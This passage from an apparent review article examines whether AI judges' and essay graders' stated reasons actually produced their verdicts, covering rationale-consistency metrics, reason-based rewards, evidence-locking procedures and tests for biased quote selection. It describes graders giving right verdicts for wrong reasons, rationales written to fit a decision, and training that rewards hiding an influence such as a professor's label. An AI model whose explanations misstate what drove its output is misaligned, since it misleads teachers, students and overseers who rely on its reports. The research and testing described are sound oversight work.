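Here $\pi$ is a way of matching the reasons, $S_k$ is the best total for the $k$-th pair of responses, $n_k$ is the number of human reasons for that pair, and $N$ is the number of response pairs. Rationale consistency (RC) is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

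In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. Response A was a set of slogans with hashtags. Response B gave three labelled options under a heading that gave their length as fewer than 100 characters. The experts and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 all preferred B.

| Human reason | Given by o3-mini | Given by o3 |
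|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product's name | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |

The smaller model, o3-mini, praised B's emojis, clear labels and heading about length, but didn't mention that A was too long. o3-mini scored 0 out of 4 and o3 scored 3, although both gave the same verdict. The example shows that o3-mini gave worse reasons, but not that the emojis caused its choice.

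The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on this measure, although the two models chose the right response about equally often. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term more often describes a model that feigns the goals its developers want, which these experiments don't test for.

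A score of 0.4 may be better than it sounds, because a human expert might not score close to 1 either. The human lists can combine comments from several people. In one case, where a user insisted that a politician had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher, three evaluators' comments yielded three points against one of the responses. One evaluator had made only one of those points and would have scored 0.33 on that item. The limit of five reasons also caps the score at 0.71 when the human list has seven.

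The ranking of the models is more reliable than the absolute scores. Replacing the model that matched the reasons barely changed the results. The ranking was also similar on 207 pairs of creative writing that other people had annotated, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

### Essay rationales from people and models

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) makes a similar comparison for essay marks. Thirty American students of Mandarin each wrote an email in Chinese for an exam task scored from 0 to 6. Seven language models, all now old, scored the emails and explained their scores. The researchers measured how similar these explanations were to those of one certified human rater by comparing their embeddings.

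The table shows how well each model's scores agreed with the rater's (quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) and how similar its explanations were to the rater's. It omits Gemini 2.0, which had only one essay in the last column.

| Model | Agreement on scores | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
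| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In Hua and colleagues' figures, explanations for five of these six models were slightly more similar when the scores differed by one point than when they matched. This contradicts their conclusion that explanations were consistently more similar when the scores matched. Similarity fell when the scores differed by two points, but no model had more than four such essays. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores, but its explanations were among the less similar ones. The explanations from o1 were the most similar when the scores matched, though its scores agreed only moderately with the rater's.

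The comparison also left out the evidence citations. The students wrote their emails in Chinese, and the researchers deleted all non-English characters before creating the embeddings, which removed any Chinese phrase that the rater or a model had quoted. The similarity figures therefore cover only the English commentary and don't measure whether the rater and the model cited the same passage.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

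Wang and colleagues also used human reasons to train generative reward models. In their method, a judge earns a reward only if its verdict is right, and earns more if its reasons match the human ones:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of human reasons. $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge gives two of them. If those two come first on its list, a correct verdict gets $(1 + 1)/4 = 0.5$. If they come third and fourth, after two unmatched reasons, it gets $(1/3 + 2/4)/4 \approx 0.21$.

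Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37% after training, but training on verdicts alone lowered it to 21%. The better of the two trained models scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences between responses, against 84.9% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. The gain in rationale consistency transferred poorly to creative writing, where the score rose by only 1.4 percentage points, though training on verdicts alone lowered it by 7 points.

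Verdict-only training also changed the kind of reasons the judge gave. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and rewarding human reasons cut it to almost zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. This is plausible, but the judge may instead have stopped writing careful explanations because nothing rewarded them. Rewarding only the final answer can also improve reasons. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), it made models' rationales 6.1 percentage points better grounded in the images they described.

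*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the key reasons in a reference explanation. For example, when a user says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer a kind reply but praise its bullet points instead of its empathy. The paper's method, also called R-Align, gives a reward only if the verdict is right and another model classifies the rationale as covering those key reasons.

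The weak point is the source of the reference rationales. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them for two of the three benchmarks after seeing the correct verdict, so they are themselves explanations written to fit a known answer. For the third, it merged human comments. Gemini also judged whether other models' rationales matched the references, and its own rate of spurious correctness was the lowest, at 1.6–5.6%. The measure may therefore partly reflect how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

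DeCert, the method that Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) present in *Judging the Justification*, needs no reference explanation. It gives a rationale three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Soundness**, in a narrower sense than usual, is whether the rationale's claims are accurate and its inferences follow.
- **Coverage** is whether it addresses the issues that should decide the comparison.
- **Decision support** is whether its verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

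The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one very low score pulls it down even when the other two are high. In one example, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Response A correctly said 6.62 hours, while Response B made a conversion error and said about five minutes. Two rationales supported A. One identified the error and scored 0.98. The other called "about 5 minutes" factually correct and favoured A for its presentation, and it scored 0.49. Training on such pairs teaches a judge to prefer the better of two justifications for the same correct verdict.

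DeCert improved the match with Wang's human reasons from 0.21 to 0.26, although it was not trained on them. But its coverage score depends on a list of important issues that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Sun and colleagues compared such lists with human annotations and found that GPT-4o-mini identified only 29% of the issues people had noted.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two responses, separate the important ones from the superficial ones, turn them into criteria and then give a verdict. The reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and how many of the reference differences and criteria the judge finds. Without a limit on how many claims could count toward the reward, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair, compared with 3.3 with the limit, apparently because extra claims could produce more matches.

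To discourage post-rationalization, Chen and colleagues gave the model that wrote the training examples a list of differences between the two responses, and had it create its criteria from that list without the full responses. But the trained judge is given both responses throughout, so it could still choose criteria to fit a preference.

The table compares each method with training on verdicts alone. The rates of spurious correctness come from different references and judges, so they can't be compared with each other.

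| Method | What it rewards besides a correct verdict | Source of the reference reasons | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Matching human reasons, with matches near the top counting more | Human experts | Rationale consistency: 21% to 37% |
| Lai and colleagues (R-Align) | Covering the reference's key reasons | Gemini 3 Pro, partly from human comments | Spurious correctness: 46.9% to 29.2% |
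| Sun and colleagues (DeCert) | Soundness, coverage and decision support | None | RM-Bench accuracy: 73.5% to 76.2% |
| Chen and colleagues (RightDiff) | Finding the reference differences and criteria | Qwen3.5 | Spurious correctness: 21.6% to 5.1% |

### Good reasons that didn't produce the score

None of these measures shows what the verdict depends on. The essay grader that scores only by length could learn from thousands of teachers' comments to cite the trial as a teacher would, and could then achieve perfect rationale consistency.

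Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded only the match with human reasons. The judge learned to write matching reasons but gave verdicts inconsistent with them. Adding the reward for correct verdicts fixed this, but a judge can earn both rewards without using its reasons to reach its verdict. In the training prompt, the researchers also told the judge to predict which response human experts would favour and to list reasons in order of their effect on the assessment. But a model predicting other people's choices may well list the reasons those people would give.

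A faithful grader can also receive a low reward. If a grader admits that it raised a mark because a professor read the draft, no teacher's list will contain that reason, and Wang's reward would discourage the admission. A grader that lists two of the four human reasons first earns 0.5. If it lists the professor's involvement before them, it earns $(1/2 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.29$. Training therefore encourages the grader to leave the professor out of its rationale, but to stop being influenced by the professor only where that influence leads to a wrong verdict.

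The reasons people give don't always reflect the real basis of their decisions either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. A teacher's comment may likewise give a sound reason that had little influence on the mark. An AI grader that imitates such comments learns what good marking sounds like, but its reasons could also have little to do with its scores.

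Agreement with human reasons is still some evidence of what a score is based on. o3 reported that the product's name was missing, so it almost certainly detected this and could use it when giving its verdict. Since o3 wrote its reasons first, they could also have influenced the verdict. o3-mini's list gives no sign that it noticed any of the four faults. However, a judge can detect a fault without basing its verdict on it.

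Training for faithfulness would need a different reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that identifies which factors influenced a model's output, then rewards explanations that mention those factors and leave out others. A grader swayed by the professor would then get a higher reward for saying so. The method doesn't make that influence a good reason for a score, so a developer who wants reasons that are sound as well as faithful has to reward soundness too.

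### What better training results show

The best argument that training on reasons changes more than the wording comes from using the trained judges to train other models. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 59%, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. When each judge supplied the reward for training a smaller chatbot, the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

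Chatbots trained with R-Align judges also performed better than those trained with verdict-only judges. Their average score across eight benchmarks was 59.7 against 57.6 with the smaller judges, and 61.7 against 59.4 with the larger ones. The chatbots' performance had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with a measure that required both a correct verdict and a matching rationale, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. However, these correlations are based on only a handful of judges, most of them versions of the same two models. Wang and colleagues report a similar benefit in creative writing, where a chatbot trained with their judge scored 69% and one trained with a verdict-only judge scored 62%.

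In this kind of training, the chatbot learns from the reward and not from the judge's prose, so the better results suggest that the judges' verdicts improved, probably because they relied less on superficial features. This is evidence about the basis of the verdicts in general, but it doesn't show that the reason a judge gave for a particular verdict produced it.

Learning to write good reasons might also improve a judge's verdicts without connecting the verdicts to those reasons. This seems to have happened with the essay grader in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* that wrote its reasons after the score. A judge could learn to detect more faults, weigh them in a way it doesn't report, and separately write the explanation that earns the reward.

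### Testing a judge trained on reasons

A deletion test could separate these possibilities. In the advertisement example, the researcher would mostly have to repair faults, because a missing name can't be deleted. She could add "Tips" to Response A and shorten it to the limit, which would remove two of the reasons o3 gave for preferring B. A control version would change as many words without fixing either fault. If o3's preference for B weakened with the repaired version but not with the control, at least one of those faults had influenced its preference. To test o3-mini, she would delete B's emojis and labels.

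She could then run the test on two copies of one model, one trained on verdicts alone and the other on verdicts and reasons. If repairing the faults changed both copies' verdicts equally, training on reasons had probably affected the explanations more than the basis of the verdicts. If it changed the second copy's verdicts more, training on reasons had probably made the judge rely more on the faults that people cite.

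None of the four papers appears to report such a test. The closest example among text graders is the deletion test on ARBITER, a grader that Islam and colleagues trained on marked evidence, but that test did not compare the results with those of random deletions.

Sun and colleagues ran a related check on DeCert. They edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the new rationale reflected the change. DeCert raised the share of rationales that reflected it from 64.5% to 88.9% for one judge and from 87.2% to 93.4% for another. This shows that the rationales respond to the text, but the check didn't measure whether the verdicts depended on the edited evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish faithfulness.

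Two studies outside text grading tested the decisions themselves. *JPO* (2026) trains a model to predict criminal judgments, using explanations written by a teacher model that knew the correct judgment. In early experiments, the teacher worked backwards from that judgment, so the researchers changed its instructions. In counterfactual tests, the final model's cited law, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43% before any fine-tuning. Better training can therefore make a model's output more sensitive to the facts, though this measure counts a changed citation as well as a changed sentence.

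In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) tested whether a model's decisions depend on its written reasons. Their model detects synthetic speech, and it states which seconds of a recording are synthetic before deciding whether the recording is fake. The rationales used to train it were accurate because they came from measurements and labels. Yet when the researchers replaced the stated location with its opposite, the decision followed the change in only 73.8% of cases, so training on accurate reasons did not make every decision depend on them.

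Xiao and Dang then added training examples in which the stated location was false and the correct response was to decide as if it were true. The share of decisions that followed the edited reason rose to 99.5%. An essay grader trained this way would base its score on its quotations even if it had invented them, so it would need a separate check that each quotation appears in the essay.

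## Procedures that tie the score to the cited evidence

Xiao and Dang trained a model to make its decisions follow its stated reasons. Developers can also change the grading procedure without changing the model. They usually use an evidence lock, which fixes the cited evidence first and then instructs or forces the grader to score from that evidence alone. If the lock works, the citations influence the score by design.

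### Quoting before scoring

Proof-Before-Preference, the remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose for judges that compare summaries, has three steps:

1. For each summary, the judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It doesn't give a verdict yet.
2. It scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it may no longer change.
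3. It combines the scores into a verdict and justifies the verdict by referring to the notes.

The researchers tested this on the same five small judges with the same misleading labels. The most striking results come from the Reveal-After condition, in which the judge sees the correct labels only after its first verdict. The texts stay the same, so a judge that scores from its evidence should not change its verdict.

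| Judge | Verdicts reversed, ordinary prompt | Verdicts reversed, Proof-Before-Preference | Ties before the correction, Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 22% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 5% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 8% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 18% | 88% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 15% | 90% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 63 to 73 percentage points over 1,000 pairs. A bigger concern is that all five judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger judges might behave differently with either prompt.

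The last column suggests another explanation for part of the gain. The judges never declared ties with the ordinary prompt but usually did with Proof-Before-Preference, and a tie both times doesn't count as a reversal. Llama chose a winner in only 83 of the 1,000 pairs before the correction. Its 5% reversal rate is about 50 reversals, so it could have reversed as many as 60% of those choices. Gemma chose a winner in 77 pairs but reversed about 220 verdicts, so at least 143 of its ties became preferences with the new labels.

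Most of the ties were probably correct, since the two human checkers also judged more than 90% of their sample to be ties. Frequent ties also don't fully explain Proof-Before-Preference's resistance to misleading labels. A prompt that listed the four criteria without locking any evidence produced ties on 71–84% of unlabelled pairs, but that figure fell to 7–21% when misleading labels were added, and the judges later reversed 76–82% of their verdicts. The same labels barely changed the number of ties under Proof-Before-Preference.

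Listing criteria without a lock made the judges more vulnerable to padding. Padding moved 9–14% of their verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 4–11% under the ordinary prompt and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. A list of criteria may give a judge more headings, such as "completeness", under which to praise the padding.

However, a judge that called every pair a tie would pass all these tests. To rule this out, the researchers would need pairs in which one summary is clearly worse, for example because someone has deleted three of its main points. A good procedure should then produce the same clear preference regardless of the labels. Tapwal and colleagues did compare language models' summaries with much cruder ones, and the judges chose the better summary at least 97% of the time, but the paper doesn't specify which prompt the researchers used.

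The lock is also weaker than the paper's formula implies. The formula makes each score depend only on the locked notes, but under the printed prompt the judge can still see the document, both summaries and the labels when it assigns the scores, and only the instruction stops it from using them.

### A checklist with rules for evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, present a more elaborate system for grading against a rubric, called RULERS. A language model first turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped by trait. The researchers then freeze the checklist and use it for every text in the task, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric from one essay to the next. Each item has a type, which determines the evidence it needs:

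| Type of item | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The essay states a clear position | A sentence, quoted word for word |
| Passage | The reasons follow a coherent order | A paragraph, with a quotation from it |
| Whole text | The essay stays focused | A short assessment, with sample quotations |
| Hard to quote | The readability suits the task | None, but the judge lowers its confidence or asks for human review |

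The judge rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and a program checks that the quotations really appear in the text. The score for trait $k$ starts from

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2|C_k|}$$

where $C_k$ is the set of items for that trait and $d_j$ is the rating for item $j$. If a trait has four items rated 2, 2, 1 and 1, $\mu_k$ is 6/8, or 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 6 that gives 4.75, which rounds to 5. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-marked texts converts the trait scores into an overall score and matches the spread of human scores.

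In one example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who crossed the ocean to help people after the Second World War. The judge quotes "oppurtunity of a lifetime" as evidence of imperfect spelling. It scores the four traits 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the system converts these into an overall score of 4, which matches the human score.

RULERS agreed with human scores more closely than four other prompting methods did in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The table compares it with a simpler method, in which GPT-4o-mini gives one overall score and the same statistical procedure adjusts that score. Agreement is again measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

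| Task | Single score, adjusted | RULERS | RULERS without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| Summaries | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Removing the quotations and the check on them lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.02 to 0.05. Each drop is about as large as the standard errors, so the evidence probably helps a little, but the result on any one task doesn't establish that. On the two essay tasks, RULERS kept most of its advantage without any evidence.

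Essay length may account for some of that advantage. In the paper's worked example, the statistical model uses the four trait scores, the judge's stated confidence and the length of the essay. The adjusted single score didn't use essay length. People often give longer essays higher marks, so a model fitted to human marks could learn to reward length directly. A student could then receive a 4 partly because of the word count, while the score came with a full set of accurate quotations and no mention of length. Hong and colleagues didn't test the system without length as an input.

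RULERS also doesn't require the judge to base its score on the passages it quotes. The judge has access to the whole essay throughout and is prompted to rate the checklist items before providing the evidence. The program can reject an invented quotation, but it can't check whether a genuine one affected the rating.

### One citation for each complaint

Requiring citations can still help filter out false alarms. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in 166 answers that other models had written from retrieved documents. In one version, they numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for every error it reported. False alarms fell about 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The share of real errors the judge found fell by only 0.5 percentage points, from about 93%.

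The judge may have dropped complaints for which it couldn't find a sentence to cite. But the researchers introduced the sentence numbers and the citations together, so the numbers alone could have helped by making the source easier to search. The judge also still raises almost three false complaints about a flawless answer, so it can evidently find something to cite for them.

### Limiting what a judge can overrule

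A program outside the judge can enforce a rule that the judge might ignore. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, apply this idea to systems that generate several answers to a question and have a judge pick one. Their default is the most common answer, $m$. The judge prefers an answer $s$, and a further call to the model produces a corrected answer, $r$. For questions about documents, the system returns

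$$a = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } c(s) = 1 \text{ and } c(m) = 0 \\ r & \text{if } c(r) = 1 \text{ and } c(m) = c(s) = 0 \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 1 if an answer appears word for word in the documents and 0 if it doesn't. However confident the judge is, it can't replace an answer that appears in the documents.

The researchers tested the rule on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. A small model wrote the answers, which explains the low scores, and a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged them.

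| Who or what chose the answer | Correct, 300 questions | Correct, 30 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge alone | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Judge limited by the evidence rule | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the 30 questions held out until the rule was final, the system kept the majority answer 22 times, switched to the judge's choice four times, and switched to the corrected answer four times. These eight changes added two correct answers and lost none. That is encouraging, but eight changes are far too few to establish that the rule is safe. Some of the gain may also come from the corrected answers, which were not available to majority vote or the unrestricted judge.

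A wrong answer can still appear in a document. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup says "Dubai". A travel article could easily mention both Dubai and Qatar. The rule also rejects correct answers that paraphrase the documents.

The rule would be much weaker in essay marking. A score of 4 doesn't appear in the essay, so the program could check only that the judge's supporting quotation appears there. Almost any essay contains a sentence that a judge could quote to support a higher or lower mark, so this check would rarely stop the judge from giving one.

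### Taking the rest of the text away

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, go further and delete whatever the model didn't cite. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and marks the ones that the explanation credits.
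3. The second model rewrites the question without the others.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new session, and only this answer counts.

In the nursing example from Matton and colleagues, the explanation never mentions gender, so the second model removes the candidates' genders and the first model chooses again. The method tries to remove the hidden influence so that the answer can change, and it doesn't require the first model to disclose that influence.

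The researchers compared removing a hint with telling the model to ignore it. They used factual questions with a hint added, such as a remark that the user likes answer B. One version of the prompt told the model to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The table shows each model's faithfulness score, a correlation like the one Matton and colleagues used.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to ignore the hint | Uncited information removed |
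|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

The instruction helped, but removal helped much more. However, this was an easy case, because each prompt contained only a question and a hint, and the researchers had selected questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer.

The results were less clear on questions about social stereotypes, which contain more information. The correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.80 for the larger Qwen model, but barely rose for the smaller Qwen model, and the margins of error were wide. The number of influential but unmentioned concepts fell from 19 to 10 for Gemma and from 12 to 6 for the larger Qwen model, but rose from 15 to 16 for the smaller one. The smaller model credited different information each time it answered, so the method kept removing different things and introduced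 new hidden influences as it removed old ones.

Removal also doesn't help when a model cites information that didn't influence its answer, because that information stays in the question. The main results measure faithfulness, not whether the new answers were better.

### An instruction and a wall

These procedures differ most in what the model can see when it gives its score or answer.

| Procedure | What the model sees when it decides | What ties the decision to the evidence |
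|---|---|---|
| Proof-Before-Preference | Its notes, both summaries, the document and the labels | An instruction |
| RULERS | The whole text and the checklist | A check that the quotations exist |
| A citation for each complaint | The whole source and the answer | The required format |
| Evidence rule for choosing answers | All the candidate answers and the documents | A program that can overrule the judge |
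| Removal of uncited information | Only what the first explanation credited | The missing text |

To test whether a grader obeys an instruction to use only its locked notes, a researcher could keep the notes from the high-street essay but replace the essay with a much worse one on the same topic. She would also re-run the original version to measure how much the score varies between runs. If the score for the swapped version falls by more than that, the grader is still using the essay.

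A two-session grader doesn't need this test. In the first session, a selector reads the essay and picks out quotations. A program checks that they are genuine and passes them to a scorer in a second session. The scorer sees only the rubric and the quotations. The program has to leave out the selector's comments, because a note such as "convincing evidence from an experienced author" would reveal both the selector's verdict and the label to the scorer.

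### Quoting only the strengths

Even a perfect wall leaves the choice of quotations to a model that has seen everything. If $X$ is the essay, $C$ is a cue such as an author label, $E$ is the chosen evidence and $S$ is the score, a two-session grader works like this:

$$E = g(X, C), \qquad S = f(E)$$

The scorer never sees the cue, but the cue can still affect which passages the selector quotes, and those passages determine the score.

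Suppose such a grader compares the high-street essay with its rival, and its selector favours whichever essay is labelled "written by a professor". The high-street essay reports the 12 per cent rise but admits that the trial ran just before Christmas. The rival gives a detailed estimate of the cost of new bus routes but claims without a source that "everyone" wants them.

| Essay labelled "professor" | Quoted from the high-street essay | Quoted from the rival | Scores |
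|---|---|---|---|
| High-street essay | The 12 per cent rise | "Everyone" wants the buses | 4 and 2 |
| Rival | The trial ran just before Christmas | The cost estimate | 2 and 4 |

Every quotation is accurate and a sound reason for the score it supports. The quotations also caused the scores, so deleting the 12 per cent figure from the scorer's input would lower the high-street essay's mark. A deletion test would confirm the citation even though the label decided which essay won.

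Luo and colleagues describe the same weakness in two other methods. One splits a question into smaller questions that the model answers separately, and the other has the model write a program that computes the answer. In both, the model sees the full input when it writes the smaller questions or the program, so hidden influences can affect what it writes.

Their own method could make biased selection worse in essay marking. They designed it assuming that uncredited information is often irrelevant, as gender is to a nursing job. But a grader biased toward the high-street essay may leave the remark about Christmas out of its cited evidence because the remark weakens the case for a 4. The method would then delete the remark, so the second grading could not take it into account.

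Several tests could reveal a biased selection:

- **Swap the cue and compare the quotations.** The researcher runs the selector 20 times with the professor label on each essay. If it quotes the remark about Christmas in 3 runs when the high-street essay has the label and in 16 when the rival has it, the label is affecting the selection. Repeated runs with the same label show how much the selection varies by chance.
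- **Change the selector.** Another model or a teacher, who hasn't seen the labels, picks the strongest passages for and against each essay. The same scorer then marks the essays from these passages. A large change in the scores means that the result depends on who chose the evidence.
- **Restore what the selector left out.** The researcher adds the uncited passages to the scorer's input, a few at a time. If the remark about Christmas lowers the score from 4 to 2, the original selection omitted something important. Adding neutral passages of the same length provides a control.

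Hiding the labels from the selector would remove that bias. It wouldn't help with influences within the essay, such as a student's non-native phrasing, because the selector has to read the essay to quote from it. Requiring one quotation that shows the essay meeting each criterion and one that shows it falling short should help, but the selector could still choose a serious weakness for one essay and a trivial one for another.

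### What a grader loses without the whole text

A procedure that succeeds in tying the score to the cited evidence also prevents the scorer from forming an overall impression. Sometimes this is intended, because an overall impression can be biased. But an essay's structure and the development of its argument are hard to judge from a few sentences. RULERS therefore has separate rules for items that concern the whole text or are hard to quote.

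Missing material causes a related problem. If the high-street essay never compares the trial with the previous year, the selector has no sentence to quote. It could write "no comparison with other years", but the scorer would have to rely on that comment, which a program couldn't check by searching for a quotation.

None of these studies directly measures how much accuracy an essay grader loses when it is given only the quotations. The nearest figures from Hong and colleagues are for AutoScore, which extracts the parts of a text relevant to the rubric before it assigns a score. AutoScore agreed with human marks less well than a single overall score did in 12 of 16 combinations of task and model. With GPT-4o, AutoScore's agreement was 0.39 on argumentative essays, against 0.44 for the single score, and 0.16 against 0.28 on essays by learners of English. The paper doesn't specify whether AutoScore's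 scorer also receives the full text, so the lower agreement may have a cause other than missing text.

Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in an answer, about 11% of the source. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, but its false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. This drop in accuracy is small, but it may be larger for essays, because checking a factual claim usually requires only a sentence or two, while judging an argument may require the whole essay. The judge also didn't choose the sentences itself, which avoids the kind of bias in the example above.

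Making a judge write more before its verdict can also lower its accuracy. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to restate the source before checking a summary against it. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, although the restatements were mostly accurate. Restating the rubric at the same length lowered accuracy further, so the extra writing itself may have been part of the problem.

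To measure the loss for essays, a researcher could have the same scorer mark each essay twice, once from the full text and once from the quotations alone, and compare both marks with those of several teachers. She should report the results separately for each criterion, because the loss might be almost zero for "supports the main claim with specific evidence" and large for organization. A developer could then have the grader score the first criterion from the locked quotations alone and the second from the whole essay.

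## What oversight can rest on a grader's citations

A teacher looking for mistakes in an essay can use a citation that had no effect on the score, but a student who wants to know why she got a 2 needs a citation that affected her score. *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, by Kim, Hardy and colleagues, similarly starts from what each group of users needs from an explanation of automated scoring in education. Faithfulness is one of its four principles.

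| Use | What it requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an error in the work | A correct citation | Read the passage |
| Contesting a grade | A sound and faithful citation | Ask a competent marker, then change the passage and re-grade |
| Auditing for bias | A complete set of citations | Change features that the grader doesn't cite |
| Training another model | A score with the right basis | Measure what moves the score |

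### Finding errors in the work

Suppose an AI grader reports that the high-street essay misstates its source, and quotes the essay's figure of a 12 per cent rise beside a line from the council's report that gives 2 per cent. A teacher can compare the two lines in seconds. If they differ, the essay contains an error, whether or not that error affected the mark.

A correct citation is therefore enough for this purpose, as long as the teacher reads the passage. But explanations can discourage people from checking so carefully. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts, such as a study's location, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had a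 language model's explanation.

Seeing either the paragraphs or the explanations saved people time. People who saw the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people with the whole article, but those who saw explanations accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so most of these explanations argued for a conclusion the model had been given. Many graders similarly explain a score they have already output.

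Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each condition had 25 people. The third column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

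| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favourable to these explanations, since the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 5. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance. Still, arguments on both sides produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which is what a reviewer looking for errors needs.

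Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people who also saw its explanation. The model alone scored 60%. People corrected 27.5% of the model's errors without explanations and 47.5% with them, which still left more than half uncorrected.

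One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument, while Palod's participants lacked the necessary physics or maths. A teacher who has the essay is closer to the LSAT readers than an administrator who sees only the mark and the rationale, whose position is more like that of Palod's participants.

Higher confidence isn't a good sign in itself. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%, but these averages don't show whether they became more confident when they were wrong. Readers also can't reliably tell when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as faithful ones.

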